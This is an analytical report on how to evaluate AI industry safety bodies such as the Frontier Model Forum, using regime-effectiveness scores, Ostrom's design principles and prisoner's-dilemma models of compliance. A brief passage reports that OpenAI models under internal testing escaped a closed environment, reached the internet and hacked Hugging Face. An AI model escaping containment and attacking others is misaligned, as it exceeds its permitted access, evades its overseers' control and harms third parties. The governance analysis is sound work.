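# How to judge whether an AI industry safety body works: the Frontier Model Forum and its successors

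## What are AI industry safety bodies, and what are they for?

An AI industry safety body is an organisation that competing AI companies set up and fund to coordinate on the safety of their products. Such bodies may hold meetings, share test methods or, in the strongest designs, set rules with penalties. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. Nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers formed comparable bodies decades earlier.

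Most of this activity concerns frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Because that level keeps rising, there has to be a rule for which models count as "frontier". The Frontier Model Forum includes any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This rule is deliberately loose so that companies somewhat behind the leader can take part. The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, used a much stricter definition. It required a frontier model to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, no existing model can do. Legislators have preferred to define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, EU law sets the threshold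 at 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training), while California and New York set it at 10^26.

### Why competitors would want one

The companies' models share weaknesses. A jailbreak is a reproducible technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. One that works on one company's model will often work on another's with little change. An attacker blocked by one company can also try another. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival can fix the weakness in its own model before anyone exploits it.

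Frontier developers also duplicate each other's work. Each needs to know whether its models could help someone handle a dangerous virus, but the experts needed to write a good test are scarce. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* lists the test among the projects of the AI Safety Fund, a research fund supported by the Forum's founders and several philanthropies. Safety teams at any company can now use it. Shared rating methods also save effort. In late 2026 the Forum published a scheme for rating cyber jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easy the technique is to find and to use. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* argues that without a common method, two companies may grade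 the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on the lesser problems first.

One company's accident can also damage the rest of the industry. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke out of a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within days Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and many others had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weights models, which anyone may download and run. The models that attacked Hugging Face were not open-weights, so companies with no part in the accident were defending a different product from the political reaction to it. One episode cannot show how closely reputations in the industry are linked, but laws usually apply to categories of product rather than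 to a single firm, so one firm's accident can lead to restrictions on others.

Companies also have a less public-spirited motive. A body of their own gives them a voice in rules that governments are about to write, and may make those rules look unnecessary. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was open about wanting that voice when he defended the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition Nvidia launched after the Hugging Face attack. He said in Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) that, with new AI laws under discussion in Washington, Nvidia was "trying to get in front of this conversation".

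### From discussion forum to self-regulator

Industry bodies differ most in what they can require of their members. The table lists four kinds, from weakest to strongest. Real organisations often combine them.

| Kind of body | Functions | Hold over a member that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | Holds meetings, compares practice, supports research, publishes guidance | Persuasion |
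| Standards body | Writes common definitions, test methods and benchmarks | None of its own, though customers or the law may insist on the standard |
| Information-sharing centre | Collects warnings about flaws and threats and passes them on to members in confidence | It can stop sending the member information |
| Self-regulator | Writes binding rules, inspects, investigates and hears cases | Fines, suspension, expulsion |

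Banks, power companies and other US industries share cybersecurity information through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), so that when one firm discovers an attack, the others are warned. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes such sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which are easily confused with it. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and is mostly voluntary. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

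A firm will share less if it expects its warnings to reach a regulator, a competitor's sales team or a plaintiff's lawyer. The Forum therefore recommends that participation in a sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report. This is a reasonable inference about incentives, but the recommendation also suits the Forum's members, because the authorities then don't see what members tell each other unless a separate rule requires disclosure.

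A self-regulator is a different kind of organisation from a voluntary club. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees stockbrokers. Its power comes from the state. US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses its business, while a company that leaves a voluntary club loses only its membership and any good reputation that came with it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are modelling the planned body on FINRA, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a body without government oversight.

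### The Frontier Model Forum and its neighbours

The Forum does some of the work of a discussion forum, a standards body and an information-sharing centre. According to its own *Publications* list, it launched on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. Those two and the four founders were still its only members in June 2026, when its executive director testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

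The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to make it easier for companies, governments, academics and civil society to share information. Its founders also announced that it would support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, but the current mandates omit this aim. The Forum concentrates on large-scale threats to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Bias, copyright and job losses are outside that focus, so it would be unfair to rate the Forum lower for neglecting them.

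The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out the conditions a company must meet to join. The company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It needs review processes that may delay or suspend a model's release, and it must support outside research, including third-party evaluations. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years. These conditions are substantial, but they are applied at admission, and the criteria provide for no later inspection and no penalty. They also select for companies that already do these things, so members would probably look more careful than non-members even if the Forum had no effect.

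The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, named after the section of the US tax code that exempts business leagues, such as trade associations and chambers of commerce, from federal income tax. It must promote the common interests of a line of business and may not distribute its earnings to private owners. It is not a 501(c)(3) charity, whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income and whose lobbying is sharply limited. Business leagues offer no charitable deduction and may lobby freely. This status is little evidence of whether the Forum does good, but it does show that the Forum is an organisation of its member firms, which pay the fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it.

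The Forum is free to lobby but has a policy of not doing so. On the day it launched, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it possibly the first true AI lobby. Meserole told the House subcommittee that he would refrain from advocating particular policy measures. In the same testimony, he advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels, including the Forum's, before creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law. Both ideas may be good, but they would also help the Forum, which shows how hard it is to distinguish informing legislators from lobbying them.

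Several other organisations do related work. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, brings businesses together with universities, media organisations and civil-society groups to discuss responsible practice. MLCommons is an engineering consortium that builds shared benchmarks, first for the speed of AI hardware and software and later also for safety. The Coalition for Secure AI, which started in 2024, develops guidance and open-source tools for protecting AI systems against attack. The newest, the Open Secure AI Alliance, takes nearly the opposite approach to membership from the Forum. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it, and Tech.eu counted more than 100 companies on its list, including Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A body that size can spread defensive tools widely, but it can do less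 about how the leading models are built and tested when most of the companies that build them are not members.

### Frontier safety frameworks and third-party evaluation

Much of the Forum's published guidance concerns frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company names the capabilities it worries about, sets a threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and commits to specific protections once a model crosses one. For example, if tests show that a model could give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon, the framework might require the company to filter the model's answers and strengthen security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) before releasing the model.

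These documents spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* (2024) described the pledge as a promise to stop developing systems that cross a certain risk threshold. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had a framework, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Forum has six members, so at least half of those companies do not belong to it.

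The update describes frameworks as measures that developers *intend* to implement. The caution is warranted because each developer writes its own policy, runs most of the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can later revise the policy.

Third-party evaluation is meant to supply the missing outside view by having someone the developer does not control test the model or examine how the company handles risk. Model tests are the more established form. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated computer network for models to attack, and Meserole cited its finding that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it. Such a test measures what a model can do, but not whether the company acts on the result.

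That requires an audit of the company, which can check whether the company follows its own framework or, with more difficulty, whether the framework is good enough. A company with a lax framework can pass the first kind of audit every year. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* contrasts two American bills from 2026. One, which Illinois had passed, required the first kind of check, while a discussion draft in the House of Representatives added the second and would also have auditors recommend changes. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to engage independent auditors or evaluators. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, these outsiders would assess whether a company's controls operate as intended. That is the first kind of check, and no law requires the companies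 to keep the pledge.

### Why such a body is hard to judge

Much of an industry safety body's work happens in private. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Eleven months later the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" all three types of information and that this had supported their efforts to improve security. It did not give the number of exchanges, identify any flaw that a member had fixed as a result, or indicate whether all six companies had contributed.

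There are decent reasons for the reticence. A detailed account of a working jailbreak can help others repeat it. For that reason, experts review all material on cyber threats before publication, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page. For biological tests, the Forum has proposed three tiers of disclosure: results released to the public, results shared with trusted experts, and results kept within the company. But outsiders can't tell whether a channel is busy or idle. Counts and dates would give attackers very little help, so the danger of publishing instructions cannot by itself explain why they are missing too.

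The harms are also rare, so a clean record is almost no evidence that a body works. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and that an effective body would halve it. The probability of three years without a catastrophe would be about 97% if the body did nothing and 98.5% if it was effective, so an observer would learn almost nothing from three such years about which was true. It would take about 138 years without a catastrophe for the record to be twice as likely with an effective body as with an ineffective one.

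Safety engineers in other fields work around this problem by studying near misses, which are far more common than disasters. AI has near misses too, but the Frontier Model Forum argued in its 2026 brief that voluntary sharing channels are generally the better place for events below the threshold of formal reporting. The channel its own members use is confidential, so if near misses are shared there, outsiders could not use them as evidence in place of rare catastrophes.

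## What standard should such a body have to meet?

Neither an AI safety body's own account nor a clean record is enough to show whether it works. Political scientists faced a similar problem when they began studying international environmental agreements. Governments join these agreements by choice, no higher authority can make them comply, and environmental damage may take decades to appear. Researchers call such an arrangement a regime, meaning a treaty and the institutions and practices that develop around it.

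The four tests below come mostly from that research: additionality, adequacy, verifiability and net effect. Together they are not an established standard. They come from work on problems like acid rain and fisheries, so the AI examples only illustrate them. It matters throughout that a company answers mainly to its owners, whereas governments answer, at least in principle, to the people who breathe the pollution.

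### Outputs, outcomes and impacts

*The Performance of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2015) follows the political scientist Arild Underdal in separating three things that people conflate when they call an organisation successful. Outputs are the rules, policies and programmes the organisation produces. Outcomes are changes in the behaviour of those it is trying to influence. Impacts are its contributions to solving the underlying problem. In the paper's example, a resolution to protect an endangered species is the output, governments carrying it out is the outcome, and the effect on the number of surviving animals is the impact.

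For an AI body, an output might be a guide to testing whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. An outcome would be a developer running a test it would otherwise have skipped, and holding the model back until its safeguards work. The impact would be a lower chance that anyone uses a model to start an epidemic.

Members may ignore the guide, or they may follow it while the real danger comes from a company that never joined. Similar failures are common among environmental regimes. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, cites a data set of 37 cases in which half the regimes changed behaviour but only 35% played a significant role in solving the problem. Publishing a lot therefore doesn't show that a body's members behave differently, and even a change in their behaviour doesn't show that the world is safer.

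Tallberg and colleagues nevertheless prefer to judge organisations by output. An organisation controls what it produces, but domestic politics, economic turmoil and much else affect what happens afterwards. Outputs are also easier to compare across organisations with different goals, and without them members have nothing to carry out. These reasons suit a study of how an organisation's design affects its productivity, which is their purpose, but they are weak grounds for crediting a safety body with improving safety. Tallberg and colleagues concede that output is seldom enough to show that an organisation solves problems.

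AI catastrophes are too rare for us to judge a safety body by its impact, which would otherwise be the best measure. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, had a similar but milder problem with acid rain, because ecosystems respond to cleaner air only after a delay. They instead measured how far each country cut its emissions, a step between output and impact. Emissions are close to the purpose of the treaty, and reliable figures exist. The nearest equivalent for an AI body is its members' conduct, such as the tests they run, the flaws they fix and the releases they delay, though choosing good indicators among these takes some work. Conduct is a good proxy for risk only to the extent that the tests and fixes make a catastrophe less likely.

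### How much of the possible improvement did the body bring about?

Helm and Sprinz combine three quantities into a single effectiveness score:

E = (actual − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

"Actual" is what members do now. The baseline is what they would have done without the body, and the optimum is what they would do under a perfect one. The top of the fraction is the improvement the body caused, and the bottom is the improvement that was possible. A score of 0 means the body changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything it could have.

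Both ends of the scale come from game theory. A country acting alone will cut its emissions until removing one more tonne costs as much as the damage that the tonne would do at home. It ignores the damage to its neighbours. When every country behaves this way, none can do better by changing its own policy alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium, and this serves as the baseline. For the optimum, each country also counts the damage abroad. Write cᵢ for country i's cost of removing one more tonne, and dᵢⱼ for the damage that a tonne from country i does in country j. Then:

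- baseline: cᵢ = dᵢᵢ
- optimum: cᵢ = the sum of dᵢⱼ over all countries j, including i itself

An AI company acting alone is in much the same position. It has reason to keep testing a model until another test would cost as much as it would save the company in lawsuits, lost customers and damaged reputation. Harm to everyone else affects that decision only to the extent that it causes the company these losses.

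Helm and Sprinz applied the score to the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, which committed its members to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. In that time, emissions fell by 49% across the European countries they studied, including some that had not signed. The experts they consulted estimated that emissions would have fallen by 41% without the agreement, because of factors such as better technology and the collapse of Eastern European economies. With an optimum of 62%, the score came to 0.39 (the rounded figures give 0.38). A similar protocol on nitrogen oxides scored 0.31. So the agreements did some good, but sulphur emissions would probably have fallen by more than 30% without the protocol.

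### Why the baseline decides the verdict

Take an invented AI body whose purpose is to get its members to test for dangerous capabilities. Without it, members would carry out 40% of the tests that experts think worthwhile. With it they carry out 55%, and under full cooperation they would carry out 90%. Then:

E = (55 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 15 / 50 = 0.30

Now suppose that a new law and pressure from customers would have brought members to 52% anyway. The body has done the same work and its members run the same tests, but the score collapses:

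E = (55 − 52) / (90 − 52) = 3 / 38 = 0.08

The table keeps actual conduct at 55% and the optimum at 90%, and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline | Improvement due to the body | Improvement possible | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 points | 65 points | 0.46 |
| 40% | 15 points | 50 points | 0.30 |
| 52% | 3 points | 38 points | 0.08 |
| 55% | 0 points | 35 points | 0 |
| 60% | −5 points | 30 points | −0.17 |

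A negative score means that members do less than they would have without the body, perhaps because each uses the joint effort as a reason to wait for the others.

If a body has achieved less than half of what was possible, a small error in the optimum changes its score less than an equal error in the baseline. If the optimum were 100% instead of 90%, the original score would fall only from 0.30 to 0.25. In general, a small error in the baseline moves the score (1 − E)/E times as far as an equal error in the optimum, or 2.3 times as far when E is 0.30.

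Members' conduct before the body existed is a poor baseline. If members ran 25% of the tests in the year before it started, using that figure as the baseline gives the flattering 0.46 in the top row. Helm and Sprinz reject this method for air pollution because countries had many other reasons to cut emissions. AI companies have had other reasons too, such as the promises many of them made at the Seoul summit, and companies outside the Frontier Model Forum have also adopted frontier safety frameworks. A before-and-after comparison would credit the Forum with things that governments and non-members did.

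There are better methods, though none is very good. For the sulphur baseline, research teams in ten countries interviewed senior specialists from government, environmental groups and universities, and a long-standing expert on the regime answered the same questions. Where the two sources differed, Helm and Sprinz took the average. For nitrogen oxides they had only the one expert, and they advise more caution with those results. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, add simulations and statistical models. They also recommend changing as little of history as possible when imagining a world without the regime. Here, that would mean imagining a world without the Forum but with the Seoul commitments, the laws and the companies' fear of accidents still in place.

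### Objections to the score

Oran Young, a leading scholar of regimes, criticised both ends of the scale. Hovi and colleagues report that he called the collective optimum "an essentially contested concept", because people disagree about how much pollution control is worth having. People disagree about AI testing in the same way. In the invented example, a company that thought 60% of the tests were enough would score the body at 15/20, or 0.75, while a more cautious observer would give it 0.30.

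Applying Helm and Sprinz's method for finding the optimum to companies would make this worse. They inferred the value of avoiding damage from governments' choices. If an analyst inferred it from AI companies' choices, the "optimum" would be whatever suited the companies jointly, and would mostly leave out harm to the public. So the optimum for an AI body has to include harm to people outside it, and those people need a say in setting the figure. Hovi and colleagues suggest a roundtable of scientists, politicians, businesses and environmental groups. They think such a group could agree on an upper benchmark even if its members disagreed about whether reaching it is worth the cost.

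Young also argued that the Nash baseline is too pessimistic because it assumes that nobody would have cooperated without the regime, which exaggerates what the regime achieved. Hovi and colleagues reply that the experts who estimated the actual baselines knew how much countries had already been cooperating. They add that a biased baseline can still show correctly whether a regime is improving if the bias stays about the same from year to year. Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, maintained that the fundamental problems with both the baseline and the optimum remained. Young's argument is stronger on the question that matters most for AI bodies, which is whether they make any difference. If the bias were steady, an observer could follow the Forum's progress from year to year but could not answer that question.

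The score is also unstable when there is little room for improvement. Bulgaria's baseline for nitrogen oxides was a 21% cut and its optimum was 22%, so cutting one more percentage point would have raised its score from 0 to the maximum. An AI body whose members were already careful could look useless or perfect because of a trivial difference in the data.

The score counts all improvements equally, which is a bigger problem for catastrophic risks than for sulphur, where each tonne from the same place does roughly equal harm. Suppose there are 100 worthwhile tests, five of which concern help with pandemic weapons, and the body gets its members to run 15 more tests. The score is 0.30 whether those 15 include all five of the pandemic tests or none of them. It is also 0.30 whether all six members improve a little or five improve a lot and the sixth does nothing, although one careless developer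 may be enough for a disaster. Scoring each risk and each company separately would help. Spilker's *Does Disaggregation Facilitate Our Understanding of International Regimes?* describes a similar method, in which Olav Schram Stokke breaks an international regime into parts to evaluate it.

Another problem is that the score does not deal adequately with time, as Grundig (2012) argues in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*. This matters for AI because the optimum keeps changing. If new capabilities double the number of worthwhile tests, a body whose members keep running the same ones falls further behind every year.

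Nobody has the figures to calculate E for a real AI body, so a precise score would be misleading. The formula is still useful because it requires anyone who praises or dismisses such a body to say what they think would have happened without the body.

### The four tests

Additionality and adequacy correspond to two questions that Underdal originally kept separate, whether a regime makes a difference and whether the problem is solved. Net effect addresses another of Young's criticisms, that a regime could score highly while doing more harm than good overall, because the score leaves out side effects. This report adds verifiability because most of what outsiders know about AI companies' safety work comes from the companies, whereas Helm and Sprinz could take their emissions figures from a European monitoring programme.

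| Test | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality: members act more safely than they would have without the body | A member fixes a flaw weeks earlier because a rival warned it through the body | Members publish policies that they had already drafted or that a law required |
| Adequacy: the improvement is large compared with what full cooperation could achieve | Members run most of the tests that full cooperation would produce, including those for the worst harms | Members agree on one cheap test a year and leave the expensive ones undone |
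| Verifiability: people whom the members do not control can check the improvement | An auditor that members cannot dismiss sees the records and publishes its findings | The only evidence is the body's own statement that cooperation went well |
| Net effect: the gain exceeds the harm the body does | Testing improves, and legislators and smaller competitors remain as free to act as before | Legislators drop a stronger law because the body exists, or its rules keep new competitors out |

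A body has to pass all four tests, and doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. Frequent exchanges of warnings between companies would be additional, but they would not be adequate if members still released models they had barely tested.

The research does not establish a minimum score for adequacy. Helm and Sprinz described scores of 0.39 and 0.31 as positive effects that fell substantially short of the optimum, and that description also seems right for an AI body in the same range. A score of 0.08 is a clear failure. A body scoring above 0.5 would have achieved most of what was possible, and it would be unfair to call it inadequate unless the part it failed to achieve included the worst risks.

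Verifiability, unlike the other tests, concerns what outsiders can know. A secretive body may be doing excellent work, but if outsiders cannot check, the right verdict on additionality is "not shown" rather than pass or fail. Verification does not require publication, because an auditor or a government agency could read the confidential records and report only its conclusions. This would keep the details of a working jailbreak secret.

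Net effect is the hardest to apply, partly because it overlaps with the baseline. If the invented body had persuaded legislators to abandon a law that would have led members to run 80% of the tests, then compared with a world with that law, it would have reduced testing by 25 points rather than increased it by 15. Strictly speaking, the lost law therefore belongs in the baseline. But it is seldom clear that a bill would have passed, so it is better to estimate the baseline from existing laws and count a displaced law only under net effect. Other harms, such as weaker competition, can't be measured in the same unit as the benefits, so the verdict on net effect will always involve judgement.

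### Rival standards

Specialists disagree about what effectiveness means. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of two decades of research, found that some scholars define it as solving the problem, some look at outputs, outcomes and impacts, and others use broader ideas of success. Several other standards would make sense for an AI body, and the same organisation can be judged differently under each.

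By one standard, a body succeeds if it has all the competencies that regulation requires, perhaps with the help of partners. In their work on the "governance triangle" of states, firms and campaign groups, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2009 that a regulatory scheme needs four: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. It needs them at every stage, from setting the agenda and negotiating rules to implementing, monitoring and enforcing them. Abbott and Snidal thought that no single type of participant was likely to have all four. An AI industry body would have the expertise, since its members build the models, and could afford the staff it needs, but it would do badly on independence and representativeness unless outsiders shared control.

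*The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* takes a comparable approach to environmental treaties, estimating an institution's capacity from features such as its membership, budget, information sharing and enforcement. It measures membership by the members' share of economic output, so the UN biodiversity convention, which the United States has not joined, scores only 0.714 out of 1. An AI version might use the share of frontier computing power that members control.

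The main advantage of judging a body by its capacity is that this works even for one with no record yet, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. But a body may never use the capacity it has. In the model of environmental treaties, capacity means the effectiveness a treaty could have if its members fully implemented and complied with its rules. A lack of independence is therefore a good reason to expect a body to fail, but it doesn't show that the body has failed to make its members safer.

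Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied communities that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. As she recounts in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, earlier theorists such as Garrett Hardin had thought that users of a shared resource were trapped in tragic overuse. She found communities that had avoided the trap for generations. She looked for specific rules that they had in common, failed to find any, and proposed eight broader principles instead. The successful communities tended to have:

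- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions and share costs and benefits in proportion
- a say in changing the rules for most of those affected
- monitors who answer at least partly to the users
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- a right to organise that governments respect
- for larger systems, local groups nested within wider ones

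Ostrom considers an institution successful if it lasts and the resource survives. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies that evaluated her eight design principles. Several of them apply well to AI. A voluntary club with no monitors and no penalties lacks two of the eight, both of which bear directly on whether rivals will keep a safety agreement.

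The comparison is flawed because the harm falls on different people. Fishermen who overfish lose their own livelihood, so a rule that protects the group also protects the fishery. An AI accident may mostly hurt people who have no connection with the company. This matters because *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists as a principle that the people who can change the rules include most individuals affected by "harvesting and protection rules". An industry club easily passes if that means only the companies that must obey the rules, but no club made up only of companies can pass if it includes the people the rules are supposed to protect.

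Tests of legitimacy start from those people and concern who takes part in decisions, who can object, and whether anyone has to answer the objection. *Good Governance at the Supranational Scale* (Esty, 2006) argues that international bodies without a democratic basis should make more systematic use of the tools of administrative law. In domestic government, these include publishing draft rules, inviting comments, giving reasons for decisions and allowing appeals. Esty accepts that legitimacy can have other sources, including expertise. An AI body would meet this standard if the public, smaller developers and independent researchers could challenge its rules and get a reasoned reply.

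A body can score well on legitimacy and poorly on safety, or the reverse. A confidential channel through which companies repaired twenty dangerous flaws would score well on additionality but poorly on participation, while a body that consulted widely and then changed nothing would do the opposite. However, Young's review of environmental regimes found that a sense of fairness helps to keep members cooperating, especially when success depends on their active participation over a long time. Legitimacy therefore partly predicts effectiveness, and it is also worth having for its own sake.

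The most modest standard is to judge a forum by its own mandate. By this standard, the Frontier Model Forum succeeds if it publishes sound guidance, supports useful research and runs an exchange that members use, and nobody should fault it for failing to regulate companies, since it never claimed to do so. Tallberg and colleagues similarly argue that it may be unfair to give a human rights committee a low score because abuses continue, if it has been busy supporting victims and training observers. Some evidence also supports the modest standard. Young attributes a sizeable proportion of the success of environmental regimes to activities other than regulation, and notes that people often overlook their role in producing knowledge.

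However, organisations tend to choose goals they can reach. Helm and Sprinz warn that if an agreement's own targets are treated as the ideal, meeting a weak target would count as success. The sulphur protocol's 30% target is an example. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) also found, in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, that regimes are better at attaining their goals than at solving problems.

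The mandate is a fair guide to which risks a body should address, but because the members wrote it, it is a poor guide to how much improvement is enough. The modest standard is reasonable if members present the body only as a place to compare notes. But if they offer it to legislators as a reason not to pass a law, they are claiming that it achieves some of what the law would, and it then has to meet the full standard.

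## What makes rivals keep a safety agreement, and what does competition law allow?

An industry safety body can meet this standard only if its members keep their promises even when breaking them would be profitable. Safety testing takes time, and a company that spends another month on it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024 as head of OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the remark to explain why AI companies might want to cooperate. One departing employee's complaint is weak evidence about a whole industry, but every company in it faces the same commercial pressure.

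### The incentive to cheat

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies have agreed to finish a set of safety tests before releasing any model. In each period, each of them either complies or cheats, and their profits (in invented units) are as follows:

- T = 5 for a company that cheats while its rival complies
- R = 3 for each company if both comply
- P = 1 for each company if both cheat
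- S = 0 for a company that complies while its rival cheats

If the two companies play only once, each does better by cheating, whether its rival complies (5 rather than 3) or cheats (1 rather than 0). Both therefore cheat and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both complied.

Repetition can change this, because AI companies release models repeatedly and one that cheats today may be punished later. Suppose each company complies until it catches the other cheating, and both cheat from then on. Whether this threat deters cheating depends on two more numbers. The discount factor, δ, is how much a company values next period's profit relative to this period's, so at δ = 0.9 a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. The detection probability, p, is the chance in each period that the rival discovers the cheating.

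A company that always complies earns R every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Call the value of cheating V. The cheat earns T now. With probability p its rival finds out, and it earns P in every later period. Otherwise it is back where it started and can cheat again:

V = T + δ[p × P/(1 − δ) + (1 − p)V]

Complying is at least as profitable as cheating when R/(1 − δ) ≥ V, which simplifies to:

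δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + p(R − P))

If detection is certain, the company complies when its discount factor is at least 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50. If the chance of detection is 0.2, the discount factor must be at least 2/(2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.83.

| Chance of detection per period (p) | Average time before detection | Lowest discount factor at which the company complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 period | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 0.67 |
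| 0.2 | 5 periods | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 0.91 |
| 0 | Never | None below 1 |

If a cheating company has a 0.2 probability of being caught in each three-month period, it can cheat for 15 months on average, which is long enough to release a new model.

Goodwill helps too. Suppose the company's managers dislike breaking promises, so that cheating is worth only 4 to them instead of 5. With p at 0.2, the lowest workable discount factor falls from 0.83 to 0.71. Doubling p to 0.4 while cheating is still worth 5 also gives 0.71, because halving the gain from cheating (T − R) always has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. Monitoring therefore matters as much as goodwill. Outsiders can also assess it more easily, since they can find out what an auditor has access to but not how sincere a chief executive is or how long the executive will stay.

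The Forum's membership criteria don't include inspections, so p depends mostly on what rivals and the public can see for themselves. Anyone can see whether a company has published a frontier safety framework, but almost nobody outside the company can see whether it ran its tests properly or secured its model weights. All else equal, we should expect members to keep promises about publishing better than promises about testing.

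### Where the model fails

The model has only two companies, and the Forum has six. If each of the six had a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others, all six would comply only 53% of the time. With six companies, responding to one cheat by cheating also harms the members that kept their word, as well as the public, because all six are then releasing poorly tested models. Members might sensibly refuse to carry out this threat, and it won't deter a company that expects them to refuse. A fine, or exclusion from shared warnings, would penalize only the cheat. That fits Ostrom's finding that successful communities tend to use penalties that start small and grow.

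The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If monitors wrongly accused a member in 5% of periods, an agreement with permanent punishment would last 20 periods on average even if nobody cheated.

A winner-takes-all race is more damaging still, because the discount factor must also include the chance that there will be a next period worth competing in. If a company with a discount factor of 0.95 sees a 20% chance, each period, of someone gaining an unbeatable lead, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With the payoffs above, the detection probability needed to keep it from cheating rises from about 5% to about 32%, and that ignores the possibility that cheating would help it win. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, reports that one reason Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave for slowing down was that AI systems are speeding up the development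 of their successors. If so, a small lead could grow into a large one, and the same speed-up that makes an agreement more desirable would also make it harder to keep.

Sometimes rivals face no dilemma, because each gains more by complying than by cheating. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) noted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese actors who copied their models. All three gain from stopping the copying, so none needs much monitoring. A body that took on only tasks like this would have an excellent compliance record, but that record would be poor evidence that it could hold its members to commitments that go against their interests.

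In an intermediate case, which game theorists call a stag hunt, each company prefers to comply if the other does, but complying alone is the worst outcome. Companies then break the agreement because they doubt their rivals will comply, rather than because they are tempted to cheat, so a safety body can do a lot of good just by letting each company see that the others have run their tests. The game AI companies are playing probably varies from one promise to another, since a company gives up little by warning a rival about a jailbreak but much more by delaying a flagship model for three months.

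### From cooperation to coordinated pausing

Researchers had analysed AI safety in these terms before the Forum existed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, and that solving this might require them to cooperate. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely:

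- each company trusts the others to cooperate
- the companies gain more when all of them cooperate
- a company loses less if it cooperates and the others don't
- a company gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation
- the companies lose more when none of them cooperates

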